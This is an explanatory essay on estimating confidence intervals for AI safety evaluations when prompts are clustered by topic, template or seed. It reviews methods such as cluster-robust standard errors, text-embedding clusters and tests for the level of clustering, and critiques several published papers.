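Data like these contain no trace of clustering. Suppose a prompt comes from a topic with true rate pⱼ, but the reader doesn't know which topic. The chance of a harmful reply is then P, the average rate over all topics. The result is a Bernoulli variable with probability P, and its distribution is the same however much the topics differ around that average. Clustering does affect how much the total count would vary between evaluations, but one evaluation gives only one total, which isn't enough to estimate that variation. If someone deleted the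 topic column from the running example and shuffled the rows, the remaining 50 ones and 450 zeros could have come from 500 unrelated prompts, with a standard error of 1.3 points, or from 20 topics, with a standard error of 2.4 points.

*Some Impossibility Results for Inference With Cluster Dependence with Large Clusters* (Kojevnikov and Song, 2021) proves a general version of this limit. If researchers know nothing about the dependence, the whole dataset might be one cluster, and then no test can reliably tell whether the mean is zero, however large the sample. The proof adds a small common shock to every observation, which gives each pair a correlation of at most 1/n, where n is the number of observations. For 500 prompts, that maximum is 0.002, which is far too small to notice but would double the variance of the average. The paper also proves that no method can consistently estimate the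 variance if a single cluster makes up a fixed share of the data as the sample grows.

Researchers can still run a valid test of the mean if they know of two large clusters that are independent of each other and have roughly normal averages. A known upper limit on the variance is also enough, and an evaluator can supply one by assuming a largest plausible correlation.

### What labels, repeats, text and other models can reveal

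Without such an assumption, the evaluator needs more data than one result per prompt. Four kinds are usually within reach.

| Extra information | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, such as topic or template | Agreement within the labelled groups | Agreement between groups, or within groups that nobody labelled |
| Repeated runs | Agreement between runs of one prompt | Whether different prompts fail together |
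| The text of the prompts | Which prompts resemble each other | Whether that resemblance affects the results |
| Results from other models | Which prompts tend to fail together | Whether the cause is a shared topic or just difficulty |

Cluster labels are the most useful. *DiagnosticIQ*, a maintenance benchmark, recorded which rule generated each question, which made it possible to calculate that its more than 5,000 questions were equivalent to only about 130 independent ones. At 75% accuracy, accounting for this clustering increased the half-width of the confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Without the rule labels, a reader could not have discovered this from one model's scores.

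In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, treating the ten verdicts from repeated runs on each answer as independent would understate the standard error by a factor of 2.7 in the median setting. That factor reflects the correlation among verdicts on the same answer, but it doesn't show whether a grader makes the same mistake on two answers about the same topic.

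### Clusters inferred from the text of the prompts

Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, try to recover missing labels from the prompts themselves. Their method has five steps:

1. Convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
2. Draw a number of clusters, S, from a prior distribution centred on about half the number of prompts.
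3. Sort the prompts into S clusters by agglomerative clustering, which starts with every prompt on its own and keeps merging the most similar groups.
4. Give each cluster a single success rate with a uniform prior, and draw that rate from its posterior distribution given all the runs in the cluster. The average of the S rates is the estimate for this draw.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times, and weight each draw by how well its clusters explain the observed results. This is importance sampling.

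The text decides which prompts merge first, and the results help decide where the merging should stop.

To show that clusters are common, the paper reports the Hopkins statistic for 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks. The statistic compares how far a random point in the embedding space is from the nearest prompt with how far a prompt is from its nearest neighbour. A value near 0.5 means the prompts are scattered at random, and a value near 1 means they are tightly clustered. The results ranged from 0.61 for HarmBench's copyright requests to 0.90 for the world history questions in MMLU.

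These values are weak evidence for setting error bars. Embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and real sentences occupy a small part of that space, so almost any collection of prompts should score above 0.5. The copyright requests have the lowest score even though the paper's plots show them in well-separated groups. More importantly, the statistic uses only text, so it would be the same for a model that fails at random and one that fails on entire clusters.

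The main tests used four sets of attacks from Garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities. The sets have between 36 and 64 prompts each. Two small models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, answered every prompt 25 times. The clustered model predicted results on held-out prompts with a mean absolute error 4% to 73% lower than that of models without clusters. Llewellyn and colleagues conclude that standard methods overcount the independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

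That last range is based on counting each cluster as one independent prompt, which is right only if all prompts in a cluster give the same result. The running example has 20 clusters but an effective sample size of 158, so the factors are closer to an upper limit on the overcount.

The prior in step 2 is also more restrictive than it looks. For 58 prompts, it puts 95% of its probability between about 20 and 41 clusters, and for 500 prompts, between about 220 and 282. The sampler takes its values of S from this prior, so in the running example it would never try 20 clusters. The paper calls the prior relatively diffuse and finds the results stable under other diffuse priors, but an evaluator with a few large topics should use one that covers small numbers of clusters.

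### Checking the method against its own results

One of the four attack sets is designed to make a model print raw terminal control codes, which can disrupt other software. The table gives the estimated success rate of these attacks and the published intervals.

| Method | Mamba-2.8B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average over prompts | 0.31 (0.22 to 0.40) | 0.21 (0.13 to 0.28) |
| Clusters from text embeddings | 0.26 (0.24 to 0.28) | 0.24 (0.24 to 0.24) |
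| Clusters from human labels | 0.20 (0.20 to 0.20) | 0.23 (0.23 to 0.24) |

For Mamba, the estimate drops by five points and its interval becomes less than a quarter as wide. The method gives every cluster equal weight, like an average over topics, so it estimates a different quantity from the plain average over prompts. Equal weighting lowers the estimate here because the larger clusters evidently had higher success rates.

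The choice of average even affects which model looks more vulnerable. Mamba's rate is ten points higher than Pythia's in the plain average, two points higher with text clusters and three points lower with human labels. Llewellyn and colleagues write that their text-cluster scores closely track those from human labels. The two scores are within three points of each other in seven of the eight combinations of model and attack set, but they differ by six points for Mamba's result in the table, where the human-label estimate lies outside the text-cluster interval.

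The narrower intervals are harder to defend, because accounting for dependence normally widens an interval. The embedding-based intervals are narrower than the plain ones in all eight combinations. One reason for this is that the model gives every prompt in a cluster the same success rate. If one prompt always works and another never does, the model treats their 50 runs as 50 independent tries at a 50% chance. The paper suggests relaxing this assumption in future work.

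The other reason is that the interval treats the clusters as a complete list. It allows for uncertainty about each cluster's rate and the number of clusters, but not for the choice of attacks in the benchmark. The plain interval implies that success rates vary between prompts with a standard deviation of at least 35 points. If cluster rates varied that much, an average over 30 clusters would have a standard error of 6.4 points as an estimate for new attacks of the same kind, and the interval would extend about 13 points on either side.

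The published intervals also seem too narrow for the model itself. With a single cluster, the model reduces to one success rate estimated from 58 × 25 = 1,450 runs. At a rate of 0.31, the 95% interval should run from 0.29 to 0.33, but the paper gives 0.31 to 0.31. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the method is more useful for suggesting groups than for calculating error bars. An evaluator could correct the suggested groups by hand and use them in the cluster-robust formula.

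### Whether similar prompts fail together

Text clusters help only if similar prompts tend to give similar results, as they clearly did for the control-code attacks. With Mamba, grouping those prompts by embeddings cut the prediction error by 73%. Grouping them by a simpler comparison of their words cut it even more, and did better than the human labels. For attacks hidden in a translation task, the reduction with the same model was only about 5%.

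Evidence from tests of ability is less encouraging. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) compared the similarity of prompts' embeddings with the similarity of models' results on those prompts. They found a significant relationship on only one of four benchmarks, a test of summarising news stories. On ANLI, a test of logical inference, the similarity of the questions' text had no significant relationship with the similarity of results. But ANLI also includes people's notes on why a model got a question wrong, and questions with similar notes did produce similar results. For example, a model that can't add will miss two questions that both require addition, even if they are about different subjects.

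Safety prompts with similar wording can also produce different behaviour. A request to make a toxin and a request to detect it may share nearly every word, but a well-trained model should treat them differently. In Hoang's chess example, linking one phrase to a definition was enough to reverse the model's behaviour.

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, built a test for this problem in which each question comes with two paraphrases and two lookalikes that share many of its words but have different answers. They measure similarity by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to possible outputs for two questions, and report that this separates shared meaning from shared wording. The method requires access to those probabilities, which many closed models don't provide. Using it for error bars may also be partly circular. Confident answers are right more often, so if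 the method groups questions on which a model is confident, the clusters would partly reproduce the scores.

An evaluator can check the link directly, even with one result per prompt, by sorting all pairs of prompts into bands by similarity. Averaging the products of the pairs' residuals within each band and dividing by p̂(1 − p̂) gives an estimated correlation for that band. If the results are independent, the estimate from M pairs has a standard error of about 1/√M. With 6,000 pairs that is 0.013, so a correlation of 0.09 would be easy to detect. With 100 pairs of near-duplicates it is 0.1, so the check would show little.

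If the correlation falls steadily as prompts become less alike, sharp cluster boundaries are unnecessary. Economists handle data from neighbouring places this way, with a method that Timothy Conley introduced in 1999. Applied to prompts, the formula is

SE² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σₖ K(dᵢₖ)uᵢuₖ,

where dᵢₖ is the distance between prompts i and k, and the weight K falls from 1 at distance zero to 0 beyond a chosen cutoff. This is the formula for prompts with overlapping topics, with partial sharing allowed. It has the same weakness, since a cutoff wide enough to give every pair full weight produces a standard error of zero. Nor is there much evidence on which embedding or cutoff suits safety prompts, so an evaluator who uses it should report several.

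### Clusters found from other models' failures

Ailem and colleagues also looked for clusters in the results. For each prompt, they listed which of 8 to 14 models had answered correctly, then grouped prompts with similar lists. To test whether the similarity could be due to chance, they shuffled each model's results across the prompts, which keeps the model's average score the same. The real lists were more alike than the shuffled ones on all four benchmarks, although the result for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, depended on the measure of similarity. Weighting prompts according to their clusters moved some models by up to five places in the rankings.

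Differences in difficulty can produce the same test result as clusters. Shuffling makes every prompt equally hard on average, whereas in real data most models get easy prompts right and hard ones wrong. The lists for two easy prompts are therefore alike even if the prompts have nothing else in common. Finding clusters requires agreement beyond what difficulty predicts, and with at most 14 models there is little data on any one pair of prompts.

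Grouping replies by their results can also create the correlation being measured. In the extreme case, putting the 50 harmful replies in one cluster and the 450 harmless ones in another gives a correlation of 1. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* shows a milder version. It grouped the questions of MMLU-Pro in several ways and counted how many of nine gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard were "unresolved", meaning that the benchmark was too small to detect a gap of that size reliably.

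| How the questions were grouped | Unresolved gaps out of nine |
|---|---|
| No groups | 4 |
| 14 random groups | 4 |
| 28 half-subjects | 5 |
| 14 subjects | 6 |
| Four levels of difficulty | 9 |

The difficulty levels came from the average accuracy of the same ten models the study compared, so the last row is not a fair estimate of the effect of clustering. Using only older models to form the groups would avoid this circularity. The row for random groups shows the opposite problem, in which wrong labels give an intraclass correlation near zero and make the naive interval look adequate.

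Even a valid grouping with a high correlation may be irrelevant to the error bar, because a group adds sampling error only if another version of the evaluation would have different groups. Qiu divided the maths test MATH-500 into 35 cells by subject and level and found a correlation of 0.40 within them. When each simulated test drew whole cells at random, the variance increased greatly, as predicted by treating the cells as clusters. The increase vanished when every test had the same mix of subjects and levels.

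### Choosing between possible levels

Prompts often have several nested labels, such as a seed question, a narrow topic and a broad domain. A common rule in economics is to cluster at the coarsest plausible level, because a formula that clusters by domain also accounts for any agreement within topics. Clustering at too fine a level leaves some agreement out. If each topic in the running example had been split into two labels, the calculated design effect would fall from 3.2 to about 2.0, and a nominal 95% interval would cover the true rate about 88% of the time.

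Clustering at the coarsest level can make the interval unnecessarily wide. Suppose the 20 topics belong to five domains, and topics in the same domain are unrelated. Clustering by domain instead of by topic leaves the standard error at 2.4 points on average, but it raises the t multiplier from 2.09 to 2.78, so the half-width of the interval grows from 5.0 to 6.7 points. The estimate of the standard error also becomes less stable. If the domain rates are roughly normal, it could easily be anywhere from 0.8 to 4.0 points, compared with 1.6 to 3.2 points for 20 topics.

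MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023), in *Testing for the appropriate level of clustering in linear regression models*, offer a test for choosing between two nested levels. Let s be the total residual of each fine cluster h within a coarse cluster g. Ignoring small-sample factors, the test statistic is

[Σ_g(Σ_h s)² − Σ_gΣ_h s²] / √(2Σ_g[(Σ_h s²)² − Σ_h s⁴]).

The numerator sums the products of pairs of residuals from the same coarse cluster but different fine clusters. If the fine level is adequate, these products average zero, and with many coarse clusters the statistic is roughly standard normal. In the running example, with single prompts as the fine level and topics as the coarse one, the statistic is 92/17.7, or 5.2, which is strong evidence against independence between prompts. When there are few coarse clusters, MacKinnon and colleagues recommend a bootstrap version of the test.

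When there are several possible levels of clustering, the procedure starts at the finest and moves to coarser ones until a test fails to reject. Testing repeatedly doesn't increase the overall chance of choosing too coarse a level. But with few clusters, a test can easily miss real agreement, and the confidence interval will then usually be too short.

Two other tests are better suited in theory to small numbers of coarse clusters. Ibragimov and Müller's 2016 test estimates the rate separately in each coarse cluster and checks whether the estimates differ more than they would if the fine clusters were independent. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, it can raise far too many false alarms in some settings. Cai's test, in *A Modified Randomization Test for the Level of Clustering* (2021), requires large fine clusters, so it can't test whether single prompts are independent. The results of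 all three tests depend on the quantity being estimated. Topic effects may matter for one model's failure rate but cancel in the difference between two models, so the rate and the difference need separate tests.

*Panel Data with Unknown Clusters* (2021) points out that these tests need coarse groups that the researcher already knows to be independent, and fine groups nested inside them, so none of the tests can discover clusters. MacKinnon and colleagues endorse Ibragimov and Müller's advice to report an interval for each plausible level of clustering when the right level remains unclear. For a safety evaluation, that seems better than using a test to choose one level.

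### Reporting a range of assumed correlations

If there are no usable labels, the remaining option is to assume a correlation and show how much the result depends on it. Kaur includes this in a reporting template, where researchers give either an estimate of ρ or an upper bound. The next table shows how the Wilson interval for 50 harmful replies in 500 prompts changes with the assumed correlation, using the effective sample size. The naive Wilson interval is 7.7% to 12.9%.

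| Assumed ρ | Clusters of 5 | Clusters of 25 | Clusters of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.6% to 13.0% | 7.4% to 13.3% | 6.9% to 14.3% |
| 0.04 | 7.5% to 13.2% | 6.9% to 14.3% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 0.1 | 7.3% to 13.5% | 6.1% to 15.9% | 4.2% to 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 6.7% to 14.6% | 4.7% to 20.0% | 2.5% to 32.8% |
| 0.7 | 6.0% to 16.3% | 3.3% to 26.3% | 1.4% to 46.7% |

The intervals are approximate, especially in the bottom right of the table, where the effective sample size is only seven. Still, the table shows that the assumed cluster size matters as much as ρ. Published estimates of ρ can narrow the range. Qiu's were about 0.04 for programming tasks from one repository and 0.74 for variants of one maths template, so the row for 0.7 is realistic if a language model wrote the prompts by filling in templates. Rare failures usually have lower correlations.

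Working backwards from a decision can be more informative. Suppose a policy requires the upper confidence limit to stay below 15%. The model passes if ρ is below 0.39 with clusters of 5, 0.065 with clusters of 25, or 0.016 with clusters of 100. A reader who knows how the prompts were written can then judge whether the true ρ is likely to be below the relevant threshold.

Assuming all the prompts form a single cluster is the most cautious choice but rarely a useful one. With ρ = 0.09, 500 prompts would give only as much information as 11 independent ones. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* used this assumption as a worst case for votes on pairs of chatbot replies. In that study, agreement between votes on the same prompt had almost no effect on the standard errors, because few prompts appeared more than once.

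### What evaluation builders can record

Most of this guesswork is avoidable, because the people who build an evaluation usually know which prompts are related. Qiu recommends labelling the sources that would change in another version of the test, such as templates, code repositories, reading passages or the seed items behind a set of variants. Seed items are easy to overlook. Several of GSM-Symbolic's templates can come from the same original question, so when Qiu first split the templates into pilot and test sets by difficulty, the pilot contained 32 to 37 questions, and 28 to 37 of them also appeared in the test set through another template. When Qiu split by question instead, the pilot estimate of ρ for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts fell from 0.42 to 0.28, although part of the drop may be due to the new pilot having fewer questions.

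For a safety evaluation, a useful results file would have one row per run, with columns for the prompt, its seed, template, topics and language, the person or model that wrote it, the software environment, and the grader and grading batch. It would also record the order in which red-teamers wrote the prompts, since they often write several variations in a row.

The number of runs per prompt matters too. Kaur cites the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that the model gave a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, but the card doesn't include the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, the share of harmful responses could be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures from AI developers, Kaur found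 none that reported how results depended on one another.

Developers can release cluster labels without revealing harmful prompts, which they may have good reasons to keep secret. They can replace each topic, template and author with an arbitrary code and leave out the prompt text. Outside researchers could then calculate clustered standard errors and compare different groupings.
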